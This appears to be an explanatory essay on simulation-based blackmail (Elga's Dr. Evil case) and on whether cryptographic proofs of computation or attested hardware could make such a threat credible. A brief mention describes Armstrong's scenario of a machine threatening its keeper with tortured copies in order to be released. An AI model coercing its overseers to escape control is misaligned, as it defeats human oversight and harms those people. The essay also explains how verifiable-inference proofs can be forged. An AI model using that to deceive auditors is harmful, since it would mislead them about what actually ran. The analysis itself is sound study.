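# Can someone prove to you that they are running simulations of you?

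## The threat, and the separate claims it asks the target to believe

Philosophers and decision theorists have studied a kind of blackmail that uses copies of the victim. A threatener claims to be running simulations of a person, the target, or to have built duplicates, and threatens to harm these copies unless the target meets a demand. The threatener also claims that the copies have the target's memories and experiences. If that is true, the target cannot tell from the inside whether they are the original, whom the threatener can't reach, or a copy that could be harmed. Cryptography and the philosophy of mind both bear on whether the threatener could prove these claims to someone who doubts them.

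The best-known case comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from a group called the Philosophy Defense Force. The group writes that it has just created a duplicate of him, named Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are at every moment indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and he is now reading the same letter. If in the next ten minutes Dup acts in a way that corresponds to deactivating the station and surrendering, the group will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

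Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender. Whoever reads the letter knows that two people are in exactly his present state. He can't use his memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind to work out which one he is, because Dup has them too. But Elga assumes Dr. Evil knows that the Force "never issues false or misleading messages". Without that assumption, Dr. Evil would have no particular reason to believe the letter, since an actual threatener has good reason to lie and could write one with little effort.

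In 2010 Stuart Armstrong posed a version in which a machine threatens its keeper in order to be released. The threat involves several million copies of the keeper, whereas Elga's involves one copy of the target. Both versions pose a self-location puzzle with the same structure.

### Indifference among copies, and its critics

Elga's argument relies on self-locating belief, which is belief about which individual in the world one is, or what time it is. He represents these beliefs with centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world, meaning a complete way for things to be, with one individual marked at one time. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals are in states that feel exactly alike. Elga defends a principle he calls Indifference, which says that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where credence means degree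 of belief. The reader of the letter should therefore have a credence of one half that he is Dr. Evil and one half that he is Dup. If there were a hundred duplicates, his credence that he is the original should be 1/101.

The restriction to a single possible world matters little to Dr. Evil, because he trusts the letter, but it matters a great deal to a target who does not. Elga rejects a stronger principle that would spread credence evenly over indistinguishable predicaments in different possible worlds, because it would require everyone to think they are as likely as not to be a brain in a vat, which Elga considers absurd. A person may reasonably give very little credence to the hypothesis that their senses have misled them about nearly everything, even with no evidence that rules it out. Someone who already believes that the world contains several people in their exact state, and wonders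 only which one they are, has no such default to rely on.

Elga illustrates the difference with a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the label on the program feeding them their experiences describes a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is confident that some of the brains are in states just like his own, he has good reason to wonder whether he is one of them. But he has seen the vats, whereas a target who has only a threatening letter still needs evidence that the copies exist before using Indifference to divide credence among them.

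Elga argues for the equal split with an example involving a coin. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no bearing on the duplication. Whoever wakes should give heads 10%, and should still give it 10% on the supposition that he is Al. Elga then makes a more controversial claim: he should also give heads 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. It follows from these two conditional credences that he should give "tails, and I am Al" the same credence as "tails, and I am the duplicate". Since the coin is irrelevant to who he is, he should also split his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate. To support the controversial claim, Elga describes a variant in which only one of the two wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Elga argues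 that the one who wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should stay at 10%.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this last step is circular. The man who wakes is no longer certain who he is, and he knows that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. Suppose he was 90% confident of being Al before he took this new information into account. Bayes' theorem then moves his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began with an even split between the two identities, and that even split is what Elga set out to prove. The objection removes the proof of Elga's principle but leaves the threat about as strong as before, because Azhar and colleagues still regard the even split as a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favor either hypothesis. They agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, provided he fears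 torture more than he enjoys his plans.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises a deeper objection, doubting that this sort of ignorance justifies a precise probability at all. A roulette player has good reason to give every slot of a fair wheel the same probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Following the economist Frank Knight, Weatherson calls the first kind of proposition risky and the second uncertain, and holds that "I am the duplicate" is uncertain. You can treat being the duplicate and being the original alike by giving both the same range of probabilities, say 0.2 to 0.8, without giving each one half. This makes the threat less precise but doesn't remove it, since even a one-in-five chance of torture is a good reason to surrender. Weatherson also shows that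 Indifference breaks down with infinitely many duplicates, because each hypothesis about which one you are gets probability zero, while the probabilities should sum to one. This problem may arise even if the threatener has only finite computers, since one of Weatherson's cases needs only the bare possibility of endless duplication.

Weatherson also notes that some philosophers think a person's evidence can depend on what they actually know about their surroundings. On such a view, the real Dr. Evil might have evidence that Dup lacks, even though the two feel no different, and he could then rightly refuse to split his credence.

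The most radical critic is Adlam (2024), who denies in *Against Self-Location* that rationality favors any particular way of dividing credence among indistinguishable people in the same world. Such people must all bet alike, since none of them has information the others lack, so Adlam argues that a betting policy can only be good or bad relative to whose winnings one wants to maximize. Someone who counts every copy's winnings equally will act as if the credences were equal. Someone who decides that certain copies don't matter will act as if the chance of being one of them were zero, and makes no mistake in doing so. On this view, the credences only reflect how much one cares about each person. A target who cares nothing for copies could then ignore the letter without being irrational, but so could the copies, who will suffer for it if the letter is true.

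Even Adlam allows that there may be a rationally compelling way to distribute credence over whole possible worlds, before dividing it within each world. The probability that the copies exist at all still depends on evidence.

### How much a proof would change

Suppose the target has credence p that there are N copies, all in the target's present state, and credence 1 − p that there are none. The target's chance of being a copy also depends on whether it should give a possible world more credence just because that world contains more observers, a question Indifference does not settle.

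If it should not, your credence in the world with copies stays at p. Indifference divides p equally among the N + 1 individuals in that world, N of whom are copies, so your chance of being a copy is pN/(N+1).

If it should, each world's weight is its probability times the number of people in it who are in the target's state. The world without copies has weight 1 − p, and the world with N copies has weight p(N+1), of which pN belongs to the copies. The weights total pN + 1, so the target's chance of being a copy is pN/(pN+1).

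| Credence that the copies exist | Number of copies | Chance of being a copy, if numbers do not shift credence between worlds | Chance of being a copy, if they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 99% | 1 | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 1 million | 1% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 1 million | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

If a target gives 1% credence to the bare assertion that a million copies of them are running, their chance of being a copy is about 1% under the rule that ignores numbers and about 99.99% under the other. A proof that raised their credence to 99% would raise the first figure to about 99% but barely change the second, because the target was already almost certain of being a copy.

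This holds only when N is large compared with 1/p. The two rules nearly agree for a single copy, and a proof matters under both. It also matters under both if the target starts with a probability of one in a billion. Under the rule that favors larger numbers of copies, the result depends on pN, the expected number of copies. A skeptic can fairly argue that p should shrink as N grows, since a million simulations need far more computing than one. If p shrinks as fast as N grows, the threatener gains nothing by claiming more copies. The 99.99% looks so alarming because p is held fixed while N rises, which a careful target would not do.

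Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and the disagreement is the same as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should still assign heads a probability of 1/2. Thirders say 1/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Setting p = 1/2 and N = 1 in the formulas gives the same two positions, with the chance of being the copy, which corresponds to the second awakening, at 1/4 for halfers and 1/3 for thirders. Bradley defends the halfer position in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*.

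Isaacs, Hawthorne and Sanford Russell, writing about fine-tuning and the multiverse, work with three general theories called Compartmentalized Conditionalization, Self-Indication and Self-Sampling. Under Self-Indication, one's own existence is evidence for a more populous world, which yields the formula in which a larger number of copies counts for more. The best-known problem with this theory is that it seems to entitle a philosopher who has made no observations to be nearly certain which of two cosmological theories is true, because one of them predicts far more people. A believer in Self-Sampling reasons as though they had been picked at random from a class of observers. If the class contains only people in the target's exact state, the result is the rule in which the number of copies makes no difference, while a wider class shifts some credence toward the copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia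 of Philosophy's entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* reports a general consensus that the standard Bayesian rules for updating need amendment to handle beliefs of this kind, and there are several rival amendments. A threatener cannot know which of them a given target accepts, or therefore whether a proof is worth the trouble.

Whether the target should give in depends on the stakes as well as the chance of being a copy. Suppose the target cares only about themselves, whichever individual that turns out to be. Let q be the chance of being a copy, H the harm a copy suffers for refusing, and C what the original loses by giving in. A copy loses nothing by giving in (Dup's battlestation is a replica), so giving in is the better choice when qH is greater than (1 − q)C. H must be more than 99 times C when q is 1%, but only about one ten-thousandth of C when q is 99.99%.

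A target can also use copies to resist the threat. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his own battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each subject to torture if it ever surrendered. On reading the letter, he should then be confident that he is one of those brains, and he should not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on such a "brain race". Proof that one party is running copies of the target also doesn't rule out that someone else is running copies under the opposite threat.

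### Five claims in one letter

So far p has stood for a single belief, that the copies exist. A target who tries to check that belief will find several claims inside it, with another alongside it about what the threatener will do:

1. A given program ran, from a given input to a given result.
2. It ran now, and it ran N times.
3. The program models the target, closely enough that its subject would remember what the target remembers and react as the target reacts.
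4. The program is conscious when it runs, so that there is someone there to be harmed and someone the target might be.
5. The harm depends on the target's choice: it follows refusal and does not follow compliance.

The Philosophy Defense Force asserts something like all five claims in its letter, though its duplicate is made in a laboratory rather than run as a program. It says it has "just created" the duplicate, which covers existence and timing. It also says Dup has experiences indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, which covers likeness and consciousness. The last two sentences make the torture conditional on what Dup does. Dr. Evil knows the Force is honest, so he doesn't have to ask which of these claims he has grounds to believe. Once honesty is in doubt, each claim needs its own kind of support. That a program produced a certain output is close to a mathematical fact. Whether the program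 resembles a particular person depends on both the program and the person, and the threatener has only the program in its computer. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether the run involves experience, and the last claim concerns the threatener's future conduct.

The probabilities of the first four claims multiply to give p, and proving one claim does not change the others. Suppose a target thinks it 1% likely that the program is running N times as described. If it is, they think it 50% likely to be a close enough model of them, and if it is that too, 20% likely to be conscious. Then p is 0.1%. A perfect proof that the program is running as described raises p only to 10%. If the number of copies does not shift credence between worlds, the target's chance of being a copy also cannot exceed 10%, however many copies the threatener proves it is running. If it does, the chance with a million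 copies is 99.9% before the proof and 99.999% after it.

In a cryptographic proof about a computation, the prover (here, the threatener) produces the proof and the verifier (here, the target) checks it. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a piece of data, such as a program, without revealing it, so a threatener who has sent one cannot later swap in a different program. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting the verifier to accept a false statement. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, which would suit a threatener who wants to keep the program secret. Attestation relies on hardware instead. The processor has a protected area, meant to run code that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter, and signs a statement of which code is loaded there. The target has to trust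 the chip and its manufacturer.

Some think a cryptographic proof or an attested chip could make the threat credible to a target who accepts nothing without proof. Others think a proof can only establish facts about the program, so a target could accept all of it and still doubt that anyone like them is in danger. A third view is that a target is better off not looking at the proof, since a threatener has little to gain from proving anything to someone who won't check.

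## The case that a cryptographic proof could make the threat credible

Almost any evidence a threatener could send with the letter is easy to fake. They can invent photographs of a server room, or a transcript of a copy begging for its life, without running anything. A cryptographic proof of a computation would be different, because someone who hasn't run the computation can't produce one. The target doesn't have to trust the threatener, and can check the proof on a laptop in seconds even if the computation took a warehouse of machines.

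Such a proof addresses the first of the five claims, that the program ran as described. If done carefully, it can also address part of the second, about when and how often the program ran. In the earlier example, this raised the target's credence in the copies a hundredfold.

### From a program to a short proof

The prover first runs the program and keeps its execution trace, the full record of its intermediate states. For example, a tiny program might start with 3 and then repeat one step three times: square the number, add 1, and keep only the remainder after division by 97. Its trace is 3, 10, 4, 17 (the third entry is 101 less 97). The trace of a simulated person would have the same form, but each entry would hold all the numbers that describe the simulated brain and its surroundings at one time step.

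Next the prover turns the program's rules into equations that every correct trace satisfies. In the tiny program, each entry minus the square of the previous entry, minus 1, must equal zero. Two more equations fix the first entry at 3 and the last at 17. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a matrix multiplication in a neural network becomes many multiply-and-add equations. Functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic, such as exponentials, go into a table of permitted input–output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair in the trace appears in the table. All these calculations use a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime, where arithmetic is exact. A program that uses ordinary decimals must first be converted to whole numbers, so the proof is about the rounded version.

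Anyone can check three steps by hand, but nobody can check a trillion, and a cheat might break only one equation. A verifier who inspected equations at random would almost certainly miss a single error in a trace that long. So the verifier picks a random weight for each equation, multiplies each equation's error by its weight, and asks for the total. (In practice, a few random numbers generate all the weights.) This reduces a trillion equations to a single claim that the total is zero. If the trace is correct, the total is zero whatever the weights are. Suppose instead that the threatener falsely claims the tiny program ends at 18, so the first two steps hold and the third is off by 1. The total then equals the third weight, which has a 1 in 97 chance of being zero.

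The trick fails if the prover can adjust the trace after seeing the weights, so the prover must commit to the trace beforehand. One common way to commit is a Merkle tree. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same string. The prover hashes each entry of the trace, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. Changing any entry changes this final string. Later the prover can open the commitment at one position by revealing that entry and the few hashes that connect it to the final string.

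*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way of treating a table of trace values as a polynomial. The polynomial agrees with the table at inputs made of zeros and ones, but it also has a value everywhere else in the field. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so a single wrong entry in the table changes the polynomial at nearly every point. One random probe will therefore probably expose an error that a spot check of the table would miss.

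### A sum checked modulo 97

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier confirm a sum without adding up its terms. For example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3, modulo 97. The prover claims that the values of g at the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 16. The claim is true, since the values are 3, 3, 4 and 6.

The prover leaves the first variable open, adds over the second, and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), which is 4X + 6. The verifier checks that the values of this expression at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 10, add up to the claimed 16. Then the verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes 4 × 5 + 6 = 26. This reduces the claim about four terms to a claim about two, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 26. The prover now sends g(5, Y), which is 10Y + 8. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 18, add up to 26,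 then picks another random number, say 7, and computes 10 × 7 + 8 = 78. Finally, the verifier computes g(5, 7) directly and gets 5 + 70 + 3, which is also 78.

A prover who claims 17 has to lie in the first message, because the true expression adds up to 16. The table shows one such attempt beside the honest run.

| Step | Honest prover, claiming 16 | Cheating prover, claiming 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
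| First message | 4X + 6 | 5X + 6 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 11 = 17 |
| Value at the challenge 5 | 26 | 31 |
| Second message | 10Y + 8 | 15Y + 8 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 8 + 18 = 26 | 8 + 23 = 31 |
| Value at the challenge 7 | 78 | 16 |
| The verifier's own value of g(5, 7) | 78 | 78 |

The cheat passes every check before the last. To pass that one, the false expression must equal the true one at a random challenge. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the cheat has at most a 1 in 97 chance of succeeding in each round, and at most 2/97, about 2%, over both.

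A two percent bound on the error is far too high when the threat is torture, but the bound shrinks quickly as the field grows. In general, the bound is the number of rounds times the degree of the messages, divided by the size of the field. A sum over about a trillion terms takes 40 rounds. If the messages have degree 2 and the field has about 2^256 elements, the bound is 80 divided by 2^256, or less than one in 10^75. Proof systems that use smaller fields for speed can draw the challenges from a larger extension of the field to keep the error small.

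The verifier knows the formula for g in the toy case, but in a real proof g depends on a trace the verifier has never seen. For the last step, the prover therefore opens the commitment at the random point and proves that the value is consistent with the fingerprint. The verifier has then checked a few dozen short messages and a few openings instead of a trillion steps.

### Holding the trace

The tiny program's output for input 3 is 17 whether or not anyone ever runs it. A statement of the form "this program, on this input, gives this output" is mathematical, and soundness guarantees only that the statement is true. That alone would be a weak basis for a threat, which depends on someone having run the program.

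Cryptographers have a stronger property that closes most of this gap. A proof system has knowledge soundness if there is an extractor, an efficient procedure that could recover the whole trace from any prover who succeeds with more than a negligible probability. The extractor works by treating the prover as a program. It runs the prover up to the moment after the commitment, asks one challenge, rewinds, asks another, and collects the answers. In the example, if the prover's answers to the second round are 18 at the challenge 1 and 78 at the challenge 7, the line through them can only be 10Y + 8. Enough answers pin down the polynomial behind a large table in the same way, and with it every entry of the table. (So this part of the theory also relies on making copies of someone and questioning them.)

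The target never runs the extractor, and could not rewind the threatener anyway. But the extractor's existence proves that any threatener who can pass must be able to produce the entire trace, including every intermediate state of the run. For most long programs, nobody knows a way to get the trace without computing the states one after another. The threatener might have bought the trace, but then somebody else computed it.

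### The best protocol a threatener could offer

A threatener who wanted to convince a careful target could proceed as follows.

1. The threatener publishes the general simulation code, which fixes how any simulated brain passes from one state to the next. They also commit to the private starting data that supposedly make this simulation a copy of the target.
2. The target sends a fresh random number and a situation for the copy to face, for instance a question whose answer the target has written down and shown to nobody.
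3. The threatener runs the simulation on that input, commits to the trace, and reveals the copy's answer.
4. The target's computer sends random challenges one at a time, and the threatener's computer answers each before receiving the next.
5. The target's computer checks the answers and accepts only if every check passes.

The order of the first two steps matters most, because a threatener who knew the target's question in advance could build a program that answers that one question convincingly and does nothing else. Liang and Guo's system uses the same order for a different purpose. A company that has trained a language model commits to its weights, the numbers set by training, before an auditor chooses the texts on which to test it. If the company knew the texts first, it could tune the model to them.

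Liang and colleagues also let the auditor name a range in which the model's score must fall, and the company proves the score without showing the model. A target could likewise demand proof that the committed program predicts, say, the next words in ten years of the target's unpublished diaries with a stated accuracy. This would be only initial evidence that the program resembles the target.

The random number shows that the simulation ran after the threatener received it, but only if the number affects the simulation throughout, for instance by setting the random noise in the simulated neurons. If the program reads the number once and then ignores it, the threatener could have computed the trace earlier, so the target should check how the published code uses the number.

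Zero knowledge lets the threatener do all this without revealing the starting data. The sumcheck messages above leak a little about g, so a zero-knowledge prover masks them with random numbers that leave the checks intact. A proof usually counts as zero-knowledge if someone who did not know the trace could have produced a conversation indistinguishable from the real one. But this secrecy can also hide a deception from the target. Xia and colleagues cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider keeps a large model's published design but chooses hidden weights that make it behave like a much smaller one, and the proof still passes. A threatener could similarly run genuine simulation code on hidden starting data that makes the simulation empty.

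Proving each of a million runs separately would take a prohibitive amount of computation, but the threatener can commit to all the runs, each with its own random number, and let the target pick a hundred at random for full proof. If 5% of the runs were fake, the chance that all hundred would pass is about 0.6%. If proving a run takes a thousand times as much computation as the run itself, the hundred proofs take as much as 100,000 further runs, which adds 10% to the computation for the million. The commitments require some further computation. Xia and colleagues list a similar plan, in which the prover commits first and proves later, among the field's open problems. They cite a system that commits to intermediate results while it fine-tunes models and later re-executes a sample of them in protected hardware, which slows the work by 11% to 36%. Nobody has yet shown that proofs can replace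 the protected hardware at that scale.

### What the proof costs

Nobody has proved a run of a simulated person, so the best guide to how long it would take is the work on language models. Xia and colleagues collected the published figures in November 2026. A system called zkLLM takes close to 15 minutes on one data-center graphics processor to prove a single forward pass, in which 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) go through the network once, for a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a trained model adjusts slightly to new data, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. DeepProve, which proves whole generated texts at once, processes 86 to 174 tokens a minute, on models with only 270 million and 124 million parameters.

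Several things slow the prover down. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. The trace is also much larger than the model that produced it. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The prover fits on one processor only because it handles the layers one at a time. The commitment has to cover all of this data.

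Xia and colleagues also ran several of the systems themselves. For one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as the plain computation. Their measurements of the fine-tuning prover give ratios of 5,000 to 11,000, but those ratios imply that the longest plain step took about 0.02 seconds, which is too little time for the processor to do the arithmetic for a model of that size. The published figure of a thousandfold is therefore safer to use. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also put the usual overhead at a thousandfold or more.

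The overhead has since fallen, at least for some models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from 2 November, presents a system named FlashProve, with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, its overhead is 70 to 95 times. (MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token.)

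If a simulation runs in real time and the prover uses the same machines, these ratios determine how long a proof of ten simulated minutes would take.

| Overhead | Basis | Time to prove ten simulated minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 to 95 times | FlashProve, as reported by Pogorelec | 12 to 16 hours |
| 249 to 341 times | One layer under zkLLM, measured by Xia and colleagues | About 2 days |
| 1,000 times | A published fine-tuning prover, and the usual rule of thumb | About a week |

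The Philosophy Defense Force gave Dr. Evil ten minutes to decide. On these figures, he would have had to decide long before any proof about those minutes could arrive, unless the Force instead proved that it had carried out an earlier run.

Spending more on machines can shorten the wait, because the whole trace exists once the run is over and many machines can work on different parts of it at once. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer of a network separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes. Wang estimates that a proof for a small 12-layer model would take 14 minutes one layer after another and about 2 minutes on twelve graphics processors. The speedup Wang measured was only 2.66-fold, on an ordinary processor whose cores share memory. In the ideal case, a thousand times as many machines would cut a week to ten minutes. The total amount of computing would stay the same,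 and at this overhead, proving one run takes as much computing as a thousand more runs.

The outlier in Xia and colleagues' survey is Attestable, a start-up that reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100 processor. That is 18 to 37 times DeepProve's speed, on a model more than a hundred times as large. The speed isn't absurd, because by rough arithmetic an H100 can process a finished text with a model of that size at several thousand tokens a second, so 53 a second would mean an overhead of one or two hundred times, not far from FlashProve's.

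It is harder to judge whether the proofs are sound. The Italian firm noze reviewed Attestable's announcements in August 2026, and its *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up had not named its proof system, published a soundness analysis, or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its measurements. Attestable called its benchmarks alpha results, limited the text to 16,000 tokens, and rounded the matrix multiplications to whole numbers. If a threatener sent a proof from such a system, the target would have to trust the start-up in order to rely on it.

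#### Cheaper checks

A target might accept something less than a full proof. Anchuri and colleagues designed a check that reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The prover commits to the trace of a neural network as before, but does not prove that the whole trace is correct. Instead, the verifier picks one unit in the output layer, asks for its value and the values of all the units that feed into it, and uses those inputs and the committed weights to recompute the unit's value. The verifier then picks one of the input units at random and repeats the test, layer by layer, back to the network's input.

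Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing single units chosen at random, but this worked badly because a substituted model tends to be detectable only in the late layers, so a test of an early unit passes. Following a path works better because it ties the output back to the input, which the cheat can't change. In their experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model, the test always caught a model whose behavior was very different from the right one. Several more deliberate forgeries also failed, including one that used gradient descent, a standard optimization method, to search for a false trace that would pass.

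This check suits a customer who suspects a cloud company of secretly serving a cheaper model. The company has a reputation to lose, and the customer asks thousands of questions, so even a modest chance of detection per question is enough. Neither reason applies to a threatener who makes one demand and has no reputation. The evidence that forgery is hard also comes from trying a few natural attacks, whereas sumcheck has a bound on the chance that any cheat in its rounds succeeds. The check also reveals parts of the trace, which a secretive threatener would dislike. It could still make a target somewhat more likely to believe the threat, particularly with hundreds of paths, but it would not force a determined skeptic to believe it.

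Xia and colleagues mention two alternatives to cryptographic proof. In the first, several parties run the same program and bring any disagreements to a referee. This requires at least one honest party, and the threatener presumably has no honest rival running the same copies. The second, attested hardware, is much faster than cryptographic proof.

### What soundness rests on

The interactive check modulo 97 needs no unproven assumption, only a verifier who picks the challenges at random. In a practical proof, the commitment and the usual way of turning the conversation into a single file both depend on the unproven assumption that some problem is hard to solve.

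#### Challenges from a hash function

A threatener who encloses a proof with a letter can't wait for the target's challenges. The standard remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover computes each challenge by hashing everything sent so far. The output looks random, and the prover can't know it before fixing the earlier messages. Unlike in a live exchange, the prover can try again in private. With the 97-element field, about fifty attempts would usually be enough to get a false claim through. With serious parameters, retrying is hopeless. Wang derives a soundness error of about 3 × 10^-37 for a 32-layer network, so a machine making a billion billion attempts a second for a year would have only about one chance in a hundred billion of getting a false claim through.

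That calculation treats the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function whose outputs are chosen at random, which no real hash function is. Matthew Green, a cryptographer and longtime critic of this idealization, writes in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that such models can lead people to trust schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the gap matters for a type of proof in real use. Their paper, *How to Prove False Statements*, attacks GKR, a protocol that chains sumchecks through the layers of a computation and underlies many provers for large networks. Whatever hash function the designers choose, an attacker can write a program for which a false output passes the check. The program contains the hash function, so as it runs it can compute the challenge that the verifier will later derive.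 It then sets its output so that the false claim and the true one agree at that point. In the toy example, the cheating line 5X + 6 meets the honest line 4X + 6 only at 0, and the cheat needs luck to get that challenge. In this attack, the cheat learns the challenge first and then makes the lines cross there.

Green, in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, calls the attack real, "albeit wildly contrived". That is reassuring for most users, because a company that pays a cloud provider to run its own software is not going to supply a program with a strange copy of the hash function built into it. But a blackmailer would normally write the program that they later prove things about, so they could build one in. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any program and any desired output, they could construct another program that behaves identically and for which they could "prove"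 that output. Testing the program's behavior would therefore not reveal the trap.

Designers can respond by choosing a hash function that takes more computation than the program under proof can perform. This helps with small programs, but a program big enough to simulate a person could compute any hash function that a laptop can. The target can also insist that the simulation code be public and contain nothing odd, though this is difficult to check in a very large program. The cleanest defense is the fourth step of the protocol above, in which the target's own computer draws the challenges and sends each one only after the prover's previous message has arrived. This removes the hash function that the attack relies on predicting, and it also prevents private retries. However, the threatener can no longer use a single file to convince many targets, because a recording of the exchange won't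 convince anyone who suspects that the two sides agreed on the challenges beforehand.

Plain programming errors may be the larger danger. If a developer forgets to include one of the prover's messages when computing a challenge, the prover can choose that message afterwards to make a false claim pass. Xia and colleagues found a different gap in the revised version of zkLLM used in some of their tests. The code did not tie the values of the model's weights to the claim it proved, so altering only the weights still produced a valid proof. If the target's checking program has a gap like this, a threatener could commit to one program and run another, even if the protocol is mathematically sound.

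#### The commitment, and the weaknesses announced in December 2026

Wang's system, like many others, builds its commitments from elliptic curves. These commitments bind the prover only as long as nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find how many times a known element must be combined with itself to produce another known element. A prover who could solve it could choose the data after making the commitment, which would make the rest of the proof worthless. A large quantum computer could solve it, as Wang acknowledges.

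A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December raised a different worry. The companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and pose no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent, but noted that the companies still urged a faster move to the newer standards.

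The statement does not mention proof systems or imply that anyone can forge a proof about a computation. It gives no sign of trouble in hash functions or in sumcheck, whose error bound is a theorem. It does give a target some reason to be warier of proofs built on elliptic curves. The companies recommend post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace older public-key methods, including elliptic curves, because the new standards rely on different mathematics. That suggests a problem with the older methods, but without the names of the algorithms, this is only a suspicion.

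A target can avoid the question by demanding a proof that uses only hash functions, since these are plausibly safe against quantum computers too. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) describes Microsoft's Magnetar, which offers quantum-resistant security and accepts programs in standard programming languages. Support for standard languages would matter to a threatener, whose simulation need not resemble a language model. When Xia and colleagues proved the same small block of a network with both kinds of commitment, the hash-based version took a third less time but produced a proof about seven times as large (6.56 megabytes versus 0.9). They found no public hash-based prover that could handle a large language model from end to end.

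New designs carry risks of their own, since a scheme labeled post-quantum may have had only a few years of people trying to break it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use.

A proof that the target has already checked remains valid if someone later breaks its commitment scheme, unlike encrypted messages, which can be exposed years after they were sent. This holds only if the threatener did not already know how to break the scheme, so the target must judge what the threatener knew at the time. Anyone with enough computing power to simulate people could also have AI models search for such weaknesses in private.

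## The case for attested hardware, and what the machine's owner can forge

Attested hardware could meet Dr. Evil's ten-minute deadline, which a cryptographic proof about those same minutes could not. The threatener runs the simulation inside a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The program doesn't have to be turned into equations, and it runs at close to its normal speed. The processor can also sign a statement about the program while it is still running, so the target doesn't have to wait for a finished trace.

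*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this works on AMD's server processors. SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, which is a computer made of software that runs its own operating system on shared hardware. A threatener could install a simulator there much as on any server, written in any programming language. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's operator never has, and it detects attempts by the operator's software to alter that memory.

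A simulated brain would presumably also need graphics processors. NVIDIA's recent server GPUs have a protected mode, but it works only with a protected virtual machine on a CPU such as Intel's or AMD's, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The chain begins in the factory, where AMD stores a secret value in fuses on each chip. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, derives a signing key from this secret and its own firmware version. The chip hashes the secret repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, someone who breaks into an old version should not be able to work out the key for a newer one.

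When the threatener starts the virtual machine, the Secure Processor hashes its initial contents. This hash, called the measurement, would change if a single character of the simulator changed.

The target then sends a fresh random number, as in the cryptographic protocol. The program passes the number to the Secure Processor, which signs a report containing the number, the measurement, the firmware version and the chip's ID. The number shows that the report is new.

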